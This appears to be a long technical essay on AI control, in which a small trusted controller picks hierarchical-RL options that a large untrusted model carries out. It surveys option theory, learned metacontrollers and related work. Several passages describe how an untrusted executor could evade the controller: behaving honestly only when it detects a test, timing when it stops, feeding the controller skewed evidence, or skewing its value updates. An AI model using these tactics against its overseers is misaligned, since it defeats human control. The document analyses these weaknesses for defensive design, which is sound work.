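# Small trusted controllers that choose which behaviours a large untrusted model may invoke

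## The design and the theory it borrows

This design lets people get work from a large model that they do not trust. A small model that they have reason to trust, called the controller, picks each behaviour from a menu. The large model, called the executor, then carries it out.

A company might use a large language model to maintain its billing software. The model has four behaviours: it can read some of the code and summarise it, draft a change, run the tests, or publish the result to customers. When a customer complains that invoices dated 29 February show the wrong month, the controller reads a short account of the situation and picks "draft a change". The model goes through the files and edits a few. After a few dozen steps, control returns to the controller, which picks again. The controller, which writes no code and could not have found the bug, only decides whether the next step is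 another draft, a test run or a release.

If all goes as intended, nothing reaches a customer until the controller picks "publish". That depends on the executor doing nothing but drafting when the controller picks "draft a change", but a large language model with access to a company's systems can do much more than draft.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, already has a precise account of this kind of split. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) developed it for agents that have to plan over several time scales at once, such as a traveller who decides to visit a distant city and then has to book a taxi and pick up the telephone. The paper does not treat any part of the agent as untrusted, but its definitions still apply here and can be used to state exactly what each of the two models controls.

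### States, rewards and value

The starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a numerical reward after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the billing case, the state includes the code, the open complaint, the latest test results and the version customers are running. An action is the smallest thing the executor does, such as a single edit to one file or a single command. The company might set the reward at 1 for a working fix that reaches customers, −20 for a broken release and 0 for everything else.

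A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a fix that reaches customers on the fortieth step adds 0.99³⁹ to the return, or about 0.68. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state onward. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value any policy can.

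In the design described so far, the controller has to choose at every step. A model small enough to trust will not choose well between individual edits to billing code, so it needs larger units of behaviour to choose between.

### Options

Sutton and colleagues call the larger unit an option, which is a behaviour that may last many steps. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the behaviour may start. The intra-option policy π picks the actions while it runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state the system reaches, the probability that the behaviour ends there. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the three parts as where the option can start, where it ends, and what to do in between. The 1999 paper gives the example of opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy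 is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends once the door is open.

For the billing software, the company might write down the following starts and ends. In every row, the middle part, π, is whatever the large model does when it gets that instruction.

| Behaviour | May start when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | always | a summary exists, or 20 steps have passed |
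| Draft a change | a complaint is open | a changed version compiles, or 60 steps have passed |
| Run the tests | there is a draft that the tests have not covered | the test program reports a result |
| Publish | the latest draft has passed the tests | the release is live, or has failed |

In the simplest kind of option, π and β depend only on the current state, which does not record how long the behaviour has been running, so they cannot enforce a step limit. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, in which both may depend on everything since the option began. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, mentions giving the option the same small chance of ending at every step instead. A chance of 1 in 60 gives an average length of 60 steps without a clock, but a single run may last far longer, which is a drawback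 when the limit is meant for containment.

The controller is the policy over options, written μ. In each state, it assigns a probability to every option that may start there, and those options are the menu at that moment. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning also call μ a "high-level policy" or "meta-controller".

### One cycle of call and return

When the complaint arrives, the code has not changed since the last release. Without a new draft, neither "run the tests" nor "publish" may start, so the menu has two entries. The controller picks "draft a change". The executor acts, and at each new state β gives the chance that the option ends, which is 0 while the code does not compile and 1 once it does. Suppose this takes 37 steps. The option ends and the controller chooses again. There is now an untested draft, so "run the tests" is available. The controller picks it, the tests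 pass after ten steps, and "publish" becomes available. The controller picks that, and five steps later the fix is live.

The executor has taken 52 steps and the controller has made three decisions. Klissarov and colleagues call this way of running options call-and-return and describe it as the most widely used. Its weakness is that the controller has to wait for an option to end before it can choose another, unless the design also lets it interrupt the option.

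The gaps between the controller's decisions vary: 37 steps, then ten, then five. A decision process with gaps of varying length is a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues prove that choosing only among a fixed set of options in any Markov decision process, and letting each option run to its end, produces a semi-Markov decision process. This holds because such a process needs an expected reward for each choice in each state, and a definite joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The underlying process and the option's π and β together determine both.

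Those two quantities are all the controller needs to know about a behaviour. One is r(s, o), the discounted reward to expect while option o runs from state s. The other is a discounted forecast of where the option ends:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

Say the tests pass after ten steps with probability 0.7 and fail after four steps with probability 0.3. The forecast gives the passing state a weight of 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰, about 0.63, and the failing state 0.3 × 0.99⁴, about 0.29. The weights add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the price of delay. The value of a state under the controller's policy is then

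V(s) = Σₒ μ(o | s) [ r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

If a passing draft is worth 0.96 and a failing one 0.60, running the tests is worth 0.63 × 0.96 + 0.29 × 0.60, or about 0.78. This calculation uses no information about how to repair a date function, which is the best theoretical reason to think that a small model could choose the behaviours. The usual planning and learning methods also keep their guarantees at this level, but they lead only to the best policy that the menu allows, and a better one may exist outside it.

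The theorem requires the options to be fixed, which matters a great deal when the executor is under suspicion. The theorem still holds if the intra-option policy is clumsy or even harmful, but the policy must be the same each time, a function of the state and of what has happened since the option began. A language model conditions on its whole transcript, which usually goes back further than that, so the state has to include the transcript. A worse case is an executor that drafts honest changes when it detects a test environment and different ones in production. Unless the state includes whatever revealed the test, "draft a change" is two options under one name, and forecasts based on the first are no guide to the second. The equations also assume that the controller sees the state, but in the billing case it sees only a short account of it.

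### What "trusted" and "untrusted" mean

A model is trusted here when people have good grounds to believe that it does not work against them, and untrusted when they lack such grounds. Often the grounds are that the model is too weak to plan and hide a scheme, so it is unlikely to be running one. A trusted controller can still make bad choices, and an untrusted executor may have no intention of working against anyone.

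Recent work on the security of AI agents uses "trusted" and "untrusted" in much the same way, but varies in how bad it assumes an untrusted model might be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is the strictest, assuming nothing about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation. Security then depends on the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that have to work correctly for the security argument to hold. For the billing software, these would include the controller and the code that passes on its choices. *LACUNA* (2026), a system in which a language model fills gaps in a program with code it writes, addresses a milder concern. Even an honest model is an unreliable programmer, and its code may access things that the surrounding program should not touch. A defence that works regardless of the model's motives covers both cases.

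The design therefore belongs to the second line of defence described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The first line is to try to align the model, so that it pursues what people intend. The second uses measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, to limit the harm if the first fails.

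*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes the Simplex architecture, a pattern older than large language models that lets a plant run on software nobody has managed to verify. A complex, high-performance controller, which corresponds to the untrusted executor here, does the everyday work. A simple decision module monitors the plant and switches to a plain safety controller when the plant comes close to breaking a safety condition. If the decision module and the safety controller are correct, the plant stays safe even when malware has taken over the complex controller. Engineers have used the pattern in pacemakers and avionics. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial settings, cites Simplex as a precedent for treating a capable AI component as untrusted at the point where its output takes effect.

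The precedent is encouraging, but it depends on two things the billing company lacks. The first is a verified fallback. All four behaviours run on the same untrusted model, so the only safe alternative to a suspect behaviour is for the controller to pick nothing and call a person. The second is a safety condition that a simple module can check, such as whether a motor's speed is within its range. No comparable check exists for whether a change to billing code is harmless.

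### Which party holds which part

The large model always supplies the intra-option policy, because the company is using it for its ability to fix the code, and that ability is in its weights. Either the controller or the large model can decide when the option starts and when it ends.

Klissarov and colleagues describe the usual way to turn a language model into an option, which is to prompt it with a goal, let it start in any state, and stop when it produces its end-of-generation token, the marker that ends its output. The initiation set then excludes nothing, and the model decides when it has finished. This is sensible for a cooperative model, which is probably best placed to determine when a draft is done. An untrusted model could continue long after the draft compiles, or time its stop so that the controller has to make its next choice from a state the model has arranged.

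To control when a behaviour starts and ends, the controller's side needs its own evidence about the state. For example, "publish" may start only when the latest draft has passed the tests. If the controller's side learns this from a summary written by the executor, rather than directly from the test program, the executor effectively controls the initiation set. The same applies to an ending such as "a changed version compiles". A step limit is the easiest ending to keep out of the executor's control, because trusted code can count steps without interpreting them.

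Even if the controller securely decides when a behaviour starts and stops, it has little control over what the untrusted model does in between. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that options could serve as a readable interface for alignment, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" much more easily than a list of forces at a robot's joints. That is true when the robot's skills do what their names suggest. An untrusted model may do something other than the behaviour the controller names, so the controller still has to check what it did.

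### What the design has to answer for

The borrowed theory leaves three problems unresolved. The menu may omit the best way to do a job, and the loss could be small or ruinous. The executor may do more than the chosen behaviour, or something else altogether. A controller weak enough to trust may also be too weak to choose well, particularly when it depends on others for information about the situation.

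No published system seems to have a small trusted controller choose among the pretrained behaviours of a large model that might work against it. The closest is probably *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reverses the roles. The strong, untrusted model does the planning and has no tools. For each step it submits a short contract containing a goal, a word-for-word quotation from the user and limits on scope. A small trusted model then writes the actual command, carrying out as much of the goal as it judges the user to have authorised. In terms of options, the trusted model supplies the intra-option policy, and each option is one command long. This works only where the small model can write the command.

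Their results on weak controllers are mixed. Wang and colleagues ran each arrangement on 96 ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The strong model alone made unauthorised changes in 15 runs. Adding contracts reduced this to 10, a difference well within chance, and a small reviewer that saw only the user's words and the strong model's command also had 10. Contracts did better when the planner added something harmless that the user had not asked for. The user's own task was completed in 27 of 30 runs with contracts, compared with 16 with a reviewer that saw the planner's stated goal but could only accept or refuse a whole command. Most of the remaining errors came from the planner picking the wrong objects when a request was vague. The trusted model could not catch these because it saw neither the system nor any tool output, and an instruction to decline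 when unsure made no difference. A controller that reads only a short account of the billing software would be in much the same position. Wang and colleagues also state that they tested cooperative models that overreach, not planners trying to deceive.

Other work covers parts of this design. *HiPER* (2026) applies hierarchical reinforcement learning to language-model agents. It separates the decisions about whether to switch subgoal, which subgoal to take and how to act on it, but a single model makes all three, so there is no boundary between trusted and untrusted parts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) steers a policy over options away from unsafe choices, in grid worlds where each option is a fixed routine for reaching the next junction. The security work has an untrusted model but no learned controller to choose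 among its behaviours.

The evidence therefore has to come from separate lines of work, most of which had other aims, such as faster learning, lower cost or access control. Experiments in which a small policy steers a large one towards a reward can show how much steering a small policy can do, but the large policy has usually had no incentive to resist.

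## Finding reusable behaviours inside a pretrained model

The billing company wrote down its menu of behaviours, so each one has a name and a purpose before it first runs. But somebody has to know in advance which behaviours the work will need.

A program can also find the behaviours. One method learns the behaviours and the controller together from scratch, using reward. Another searches a pretrained model for behaviours it already has and for a signal that triggers each one. The second method fits the design better, because people use a large model for skills it already has. Either way, the behaviours are unlabelled, so people have to work out afterwards what each one does.

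### Why options learned from reward tend to collapse

The best-known method for learning options end to end is the option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017. Its critic estimates Q(s, o), the expected return from state s if option o is running. The rest of the method adjusts the intra-option policies and termination conditions in small steps toward higher expected return. The designer has to choose the number of options but doesn't have to supply any subgoals.

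The trouble comes from the rule for termination. When option o reaches state s, the algorithm compares carrying on with choosing afresh:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

A is Q(s, o), the value of continuing option o in state s, minus V(s), the value of letting the controller pick again. The algorithm makes o more likely to end in s if A is negative and less likely if A is positive. If the controller always picks the option with the highest Q, V(s) equals that highest Q, so A is never positive. For example, if the best option is worth 0.80, an option worth 0.78 has A = −0.02 and becomes more likely to end. The best option has A = 0, so the algorithm doesn't make it more likely to continue. Over training, options tend to get shorter until many last a single step.

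A controller that sometimes picks at random can have the opposite effect. If it chooses with equal probability between options worth 0.80 and 0.70, V(s) is 0.75 and the better option has A = +0.05. That option runs longer, gets more training, improves further and may end up doing the whole task. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a single option with a flexible enough policy can already behave optimally.

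Both outcomes are useless for control, because one-step options make the controller do the executor's work and a single all-purpose option leaves it with nothing to choose. Bacon and colleagues added a small constant to A to keep options from shrinking, and Harb and colleagues later penalised each switch with a "deliberation cost". Both methods lengthen the options, but the designer has to guess the right constant or penalty, and longer options are not necessarily more sensible.

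### Subgoals inside a next-action predictor

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, searched for reusable behaviours inside a pretrained model instead. A model trained to predict what a goal-seeking agent does next has to infer the agent's goal, just as predicting a person's next step across a room requires knowing which door they are heading for. The model might therefore contain something like options, although nobody trained it to have any.

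The tests used two simulated environments. In the first, an agent moves one cell at a time on a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, and has to step on colours in a set order. In the second, a four-legged robot known as the ant has the same task on a 4 by 4 grid with four colours, but has to walk by setting the torque at eight joints. The reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt.

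Expert agents first produced many runs of tasks, each a short sequence of subgoals. The grid world had 16 tasks of three subgoals each, and each subgoal was to visit a fixed pair of colours one after the other. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer from scratch to predict the experts' actions in the grid world, and a recurrent model for the ant. The data contained no rewards or goals. The grid-world test had six subgoals in a row, and none of its transitions from one pair to the next had appeared in training. In the ant's test, too, each colour followed one that it had never directly followed in training.

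The team tested whether the transformer represented subgoals by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. With four subgoals to choose between, probe accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network. Some errors are unavoidable because the first steps towards red may also be the first steps towards green. The probes became more confident as a run went on and the destination became clear.

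A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U, holding the model itself fixed, and inserted it between two layers:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the residual stream at that layer. The added term is U times e, so it depends on what the model is processing, whereas a plain steering vector is the same every time. In the grid world, U had rank 16 and about 8,000 parameters, while the model's dimensions imply roughly three million. Switching on the right matrices by hand, in the right order, solved the unseen tasks at a high rate.

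The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from the middle through the last layer. A layer where probes can read a goal may therefore be a poor place to change it, probably because turning a subgoal into a particular movement takes several layers and a change near the output comes too late.

### Finding the behaviours without labels

Those matrices needed a label for the subgoal at every step. Kobayashi and colleagues then built a second network, the metacontroller, that does without labels. It has an encoder, a switching unit and a decoder, and acts on the frozen model at mid-depth. At each step it does the following:

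1. The encoder reads the residual stream and outputs the mean μₜ and variance Σₜ of a normal distribution. A draw from this distribution gives a candidate code z̃ₜ of eight numbers.
2. The switching unit outputs βₜ, between 0 and 1, which mixes the candidate with the previous code: zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.
3. The decoder turns zₜ into a matrix Uₜ, and the activations change from e to e + Uₜe.

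Suppose one entry of the old code is 1.0 and the candidate's is −0.5. If β is 0.02, the entry becomes 0.97 and the current behaviour continues. If β is 0.98, it becomes −0.47 and a new behaviour begins. So z selects the option, and β acts as the termination condition.

During training the encoder sees the whole run, including the future, because early steps often do not reveal where an agent is going. The switching unit sees only the past, so it still works once the system is running live. The loss at each step is

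−ln p(aₜ | o₁…ₜ, z₁…ₜ) + α · KL( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is the error in predicting the expert's action aₜ from the observations o and the codes. An encoder with access to future steps could reduce this error by writing every coming action into the code. The second term, weighted by α, penalises this by measuring how far the candidate's distribution is from a standard normal. For a single number, this distance is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero for a candidate with μ = 0 and σ = 1, which carries no information, and about 3.8 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which keeps the number close to 2.

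When β is near 0, the candidate code has no effect, so making it uninformative avoids the penalty for informative codes without harming prediction. The metacontroller can therefore predict well with the smallest penalty by sending one informative code when the agent changes goal and holding it until the next change. It learned to do this. β stayed near 0 and jumped to about 1 when the expert's subgoal changed, and these jumps matched the true boundaries almost perfectly, although the loss has no penalty for switching itself.

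However, the base model formed its subgoals even when the experts made random errors, but the metacontroller became worse at finding them as the demonstrations it was trained on became less optimal, and records of programmers fixing billing software would be far from optimal.

### Why the base model has to stay frozen

Kobayashi and colleagues also tried training the base model and the metacontroller together on the same loss. For most values of α, the metacontroller then switched only once, at the start of the run. In the grid world both networks started from random weights, but the ant's base model was already pretrained, so pretraining alone does not prevent this collapse.

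They compared the two arrangements by varying α and plotting prediction error against the amount of information in the code. With a frozen model, the error drops sharply where the switches line up with the subgoals, so a little more information there gives much better predictions. A wide range of α therefore leads to the right boundaries. With co-training, the drop disappears. The comparison used one randomly chosen base model and ten seeds for each value of α.

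This is probably because a base model that is free to change can learn to produce the entire route from one code. A frozen model cannot learn this, so the metacontroller has to supply each subgoal when it is due. Similarly, when both levels of the option-critic learn together, the division of labour between them can disappear.

Freezing the large model also helps keep the options fixed, as the theory requires, because a given code acts on the same network each time. If the company updates the model, it will have to train a new metacontroller and find out again what the codes do.

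### Internal reinforcement learning

The last step was to learn the long test tasks from reward alone. Kobayashi and colleagues first tried the usual approach of fine-tuning the pretrained model on its own actions. They used a version of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Randomly sampling individual actions, the counterpart of a language model's tokens, completes the task about once in a million tries, which leaves almost no reward to learn from. The model kept reproducing sequences from its training data and did not try new combinations of subgoals.

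Internal reinforcement learning trains a new policy to choose codes rather than individual actions. The policy, a recurrent network with one layer, replaces the encoder, which needs future information that is no longer available. It reads the residual stream and picks a code. Everything else counts as its environment, including the frozen model, the decoder and the switching unit. The model acts under that code until β passes a threshold. The policy then receives the accumulated reward and the new activations, and picks again. In option theory, this is call-and-return, with the small policy as the controller and the frozen model as the executor.

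Over 30 runs in each environment (three metacontrollers for each of ten base models), internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate, while none of the baselines did so within a million episodes. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, CompILE (an earlier method for learning behaviours from unlabelled demonstrations), and a metacontroller co-trained with its base model. Scores for the ant are relative to an expert that completes only 70% of the test runs, so a perfect score would mean matching that expert.

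Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a baseline metacontroller without long behaviours, fixing β at 1 so that it chose a new code at every step. Random codes gave it a high initial success rate, but learning from those successes did not improve its policy. When the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which choices earned it, and every extra choice adds noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that noise in ordinary fine-tuning grows with the number of steps and the dimensions of the action, while noise in internal learning does not. It grows instead with the dimensions of the code, which has only eight.

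### What changes when the model is untrusted

These experiments come closest to showing that a small policy can find and use long behaviours inside a larger model, but their setting is very different from the billing company's. The tasks are toy problems that divide neatly into subgoals, and the base models are tiny networks trained from scratch on those same tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the size of the advantage should be interpreted with care because the setting is controlled. They aimed to speed up learning and make no claims about safety.

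The larger difficulty is that the controller depends on the base model for its information. The policy observes the environment only through the base model's residual stream. The switching unit, which determines when a behaviour ends, also reads that stream, and the metacontroller learned both its codes and its switching from it. This is efficient when the model is cooperative, but an untrusted model would be supplying the controller's evidence and influencing when its own behaviour stops, so the metacontroller's small size is not enough to make it trustworthy.

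Trusted code could take over part of this job by forcing a switch after a fixed number of steps. The ant experiments give some support for this. Kobayashi and colleagues forced a switch at step 30, sometimes while the ant was heading elsewhere, and in some runs the ant turned round.

There are also infinitely many codes, since each is a point in an eight-dimensional space, and a policy trained on reward may settle on one that nobody has examined. To turn the code space into a menu, people would have to choose a finite set of codes, test each one and stop the controller from using any others. The reinforcement learning experiments did not restrict the policy in this way, so they do not show how well it would perform with such a menu.

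### Persistent modes in language models

Whether large language models contain comparable behaviours is a separate matter. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for them by comparing four ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length. They took the residual stream at the end of each sentence of a model's written reasoning, compressed it to a short vector z, and fitted a switching model:

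zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ zₜ + bₛ + noise

The hidden state s takes one of K values and determines which A and b apply. It stays the same or changes from one sentence to the next with fixed probabilities. A state that lasts many sentences would be a candidate option. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge, before and after reasoning training.

| Model | States in effective use | Chance of staying in a state | Distance of the switching pattern from uniform |
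|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Harrasse and colleagues emphasise the last column, distance from uniform, which is the only one to rise clearly for every model. However, it depends partly on the other columns. If staying in the same state is the only transition with a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of states, the distance from uniform equals the probability of staying minus 1/K. For the 14-billion model, that gives 0.78 − 1/3.00 = 0.45 before and 0.77 − 1/5.80 = 0.60 after, close to the 0.43 and 0.58 in the table. The increase in that model therefore mostly reflects a larger number of states.

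A fairer test of persistence holds the number of states, K, fixed, because dividing the same reasoning into more states makes each visit shorter. With K at five, the chance of staying in the same state rose in all 12 combinations of the three smaller models and four datasets. On school mathematics problems that both versions of a model had solved, the average visit lengthened from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 2.2 to 4.7 in the smallest. Shuffling the sentences made the switching model predict worse than a single linear rule, so the states depend on the order of the reasoning. Reasoning training therefore seems to strengthen persistent modes, though the chance of staying fell in one training run on the Llama model.

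The cause is less clear. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding a whole chain of reasoning favours sticking with a strategy, and they use this idea to prove a lower bound on persistence. The proof assumes that the current strategy is usually worth clearly more than the alternatives, which is much of what needs explaining. In addition, three of the four reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, not directly from reward.

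The results are also mixed on whether the modes exist before reasoning training. Harrasse and colleagues conclude from the training run that pretraining does not supply the structure. But in another test, a switching model fitted to one version partly predicts the other, and they conclude from this that training reorganises a scaffold already present. This matters to a company hoping to discover a menu of behaviours, because further training may alter a behaviour that reasoning training creates.

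They also tried steering the original models towards the switching pattern of the reasoning versions. Among problems where an original model had failed all eight attempts, the steered model solved 22% to 60% within eight tries, depending on the model and dataset. This comparison favours steering because the team chose the problems for those eight failures and counted the unsteered score as zero. Eight fresh attempts without steering would probably have solved some of them.

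### Attempts at larger scale

Nobody seems to have published a version of Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller trained on a language model. Several projects from 2026 reproduce parts of it, but each lacks something the billing company would want.

Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, kept a 1.7-billion-parameter language model frozen and added a code with ten possible values that shifts the activations just before the output. But each option lasts only one token, so the controller has to choose at every token. With the best value chosen each time, the system correctly answered about 70% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, compared with 51% for conventional fine-tuning. The 70% is a ceiling, because the encoder that picks the best value has seen the correct next token, and a choice among ten can reveal up to 3.3 bits about it. Sharma and colleagues trained a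 small policy to imitate that encoder without seeing the next token, and left reinforcement learning for later work.

*Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) uses longer behaviours. It has 32 codes, each of which adds a learned vector to the residual stream for four tokens. Across models of up to 8 billion parameters, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 6.6 percentage points on four question-answering tests. The method trains the language model and its codes together, the arrangement that collapsed for Kobayashi and colleagues. Here the fixed length rules out a collapse to a single switch, and a term in the loss keeps many codes in use. However, the fixed length also means that a behaviour can't end when its task is complete, and the codes belong to a model that changed to accommodate them.

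Neither project tests whether a code should change between phases of reasoning. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that it should, because the best steering direction differs between phases such as forming a hypothesis and working it through, so a constant steering vector will be wrong part of the time. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) makes the direction depend on the model's state. It uses the largest model so far, Kimi 2.6, which has a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token. The states come from clustering activations at layer 36, and the steering directions come from layer 48. The states and directions match almost one to one, which suggests that a large model's internal state is a good guide to which steering direction suits it. However, clustering does not learn when a behaviour should end.

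A controller can also work without using the model's activations. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a controller on whether final answers are correct, and the controller decides how much further a frozen model should reason. With a 32-billion-parameter model that was not used to train the controller, average accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 57.8% for ACTS, an earlier external controller. This transfer is encouraging for anyone who has to replace the executor, but the controller decides how much the model reasons more than what it does.

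### Whether a behaviour matches its name

Each discovered behaviour starts as a code, and someone then names it by guessing what the code does. In a menu written by a person, the name comes first, and the behaviour may fail to match it.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested one such guess. They let the ant run under random codes, selected the runs in which it visited only one object, and kept the codes that were active during the visit. They treated codes from visits to the blue cell as meaning "go to blue". When they injected these codes at step 30 in new layouts, the ant reached the blue cell in 36% of runs, up from 23% without the code. In a second test, the code for one object had to take the ant there straight after another object, in an order absent from training. Success rose from 10% to 24%.

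The codes clearly affect behaviour, including in situations other than the ones that produced them. But an ant told to "go to blue" failed to get there in nearly two-thirds of runs, so the name describes only a tendency. That is enough for a learning algorithm that can try again, but a controller that relies on "draft a change" to mean drafting and nothing else needs names that predict behaviour much more reliably.

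Automatic naming can also hide differences between behaviours. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label options from their start and end states. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about finding keys and opening doors, two options received the same label, "right ladder to middle ladder", although the agent held a key in only one of them. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the agent can reuse the movement. In their simulated office, the labelling model's input records only whether the agent has picked up or delivered coffee and mail, so a route through the plants that the agent is supposed to avoid would get the same label as a route around them. A separate module has to catch the difference. The billing menu has the same gap because it also describes behaviours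 by their starts and ends.

The states that Harrasse and colleagues found in language models only partly fit human names. They had a 7-billion-parameter model label sentences by stage of reasoning, then compared the labels with the states. In the smallest model, a single state contained 78% of the sentences about handling uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. "Self-monitoring" is a reasonable name for that state, but the state combines two activities and misses some sentences from each. Sentences that set up the problem or made a plan tended to be spread over several states, so a menu built from these states would have no single entry for planning.

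Intervening on a state gives better evidence of what it does than observing when it occurs. When Yu and colleagues removed individual codes, performance fell on particular subtasks, for example in adding six-digit numbers. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six directions, each named for a state the model has about itself. Even in the largest model, some directions that had the predicted effect when added alone did not have it when all six were added at once. Adding all six moved one of the six measures as predicted in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, five in a model with 30 billion and four in one with 235 billion.

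None of these tests establishes that a behaviour does only what its name describes. Repeated trials can limit the estimated risk. If a code runs 300 times without departing from its name, the departure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Even at 1%, the chance of at least one departure in 100 uses is 63%. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure with an executor that may recognise a test. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a departure. Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether the ant reached the blue cell, and a code could pass that test while also making the ant do something nobody measured.

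## How a small controller learns to direct a larger model

A menu of reliable behaviours is of little use until the controller knows when to pick each one. The earlier calculations for the billing software used assumed values for the chance of passing the tests and the value of a passing draft. A real company would not know these numbers, so the controller has to learn from experience what each choice is worth.

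### Values over options

Let Q*(s, o) be the expected return from starting option o in state s and then making the best choices the menu allows. It satisfies the Bellman equation for options:

Q*(s, o) = r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, o) · maxₒ′ Q*(s′, o′)

The terms r and p are the same as before, and the maximum is over the options that may start in s′. An option's value is the reward it earns while it runs, plus the discounted value of the best option available in the state where it ends.

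When r and p are unknown, the controller can use Q-learning, which Sutton and colleagues describe in a form for options. It starts from guesses and corrects one of them each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ R + γᵏ · maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

R is the discounted reward received while the option ran, k is the number of steps it lasted, and s′ is the state it ended in. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate.

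Suppose a complaint arrives and the controller estimates the value of "draft a change" at 0.40. It picks that option, which runs for 37 steps, produces no reward and ends with an untested draft. At that point, the option with the highest estimated value is to run the tests, at 0.78. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the new target for the value of drafting is 0.99³⁷ × 0.78, or about 0.54. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the controller moves its estimate a tenth of the way to that target, from 0.40 to about 0.41.

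The update needs only a reward, a step count and an end state, but an untrusted executor can influence all three. If the executor had stopped after 20 steps, the same calculation would have given 0.64, even if the quicker draft was worse in a way the state does not record.

Rare disasters are harder to learn about. The value of 0.96 for a passing draft is correct only if the release always works. If a fraction q of such releases breaks, at a reward of −20 each, the value falls to 0.96 × (1 − 21q), which is negative once q exceeds 4.8%. The controller therefore has to distinguish a breakage rate of 2% from one of 5%. Learning to do so from live releases would take a few hundred releases, several of which would break.

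### Why fewer, longer decisions help

A successful run in the billing case takes 52 steps, but the controller makes only three decisions. If all its value estimates start at zero, the first success raises only the estimate for "publish", because the reward arrives while that option is running. On the second successful run, "run the tests" ends in a state that now has a positive value, so its estimate rises too. The estimate for "draft a change" rises on the third. If the controller chose every step, this form of Q-learning would need 52 successes to raise the estimate for the first choice.

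Other algorithms spread the reward back faster, but they still need more attempts to separate useful choices from useless ones when each attempt contains more choices. In the internal reinforcement learning experiments, the noise from these extra choices held back the policy that chose a new code at every step.

### ToolOrchestra

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained Orchestrator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to direct other models, some of them far larger. They started from the open model Qwen3-8B. At each of up to 50 turns, Orchestrator reasons in writing, picks a tool, writes a request and reads the response. Its tools include web search, a Python interpreter, specialised models for code and mathematics, and general models such as GPT-5. A call to one of these models is roughly an option that ends when the model returns its answer.

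The reward combines success, cost, speed and the user's preferences:

R = P · M if the attempt solves the task, and 0 otherwise

M lists how often the attempt called each tool, whether the attempt succeeded, and its cost and duration, both as negative numbers. Each entry is rescaled across the attempts being compared, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. P contains the user's weights, each between 0 and 1. For example, a company with confidential data can put weight on the tools that run on its own servers.

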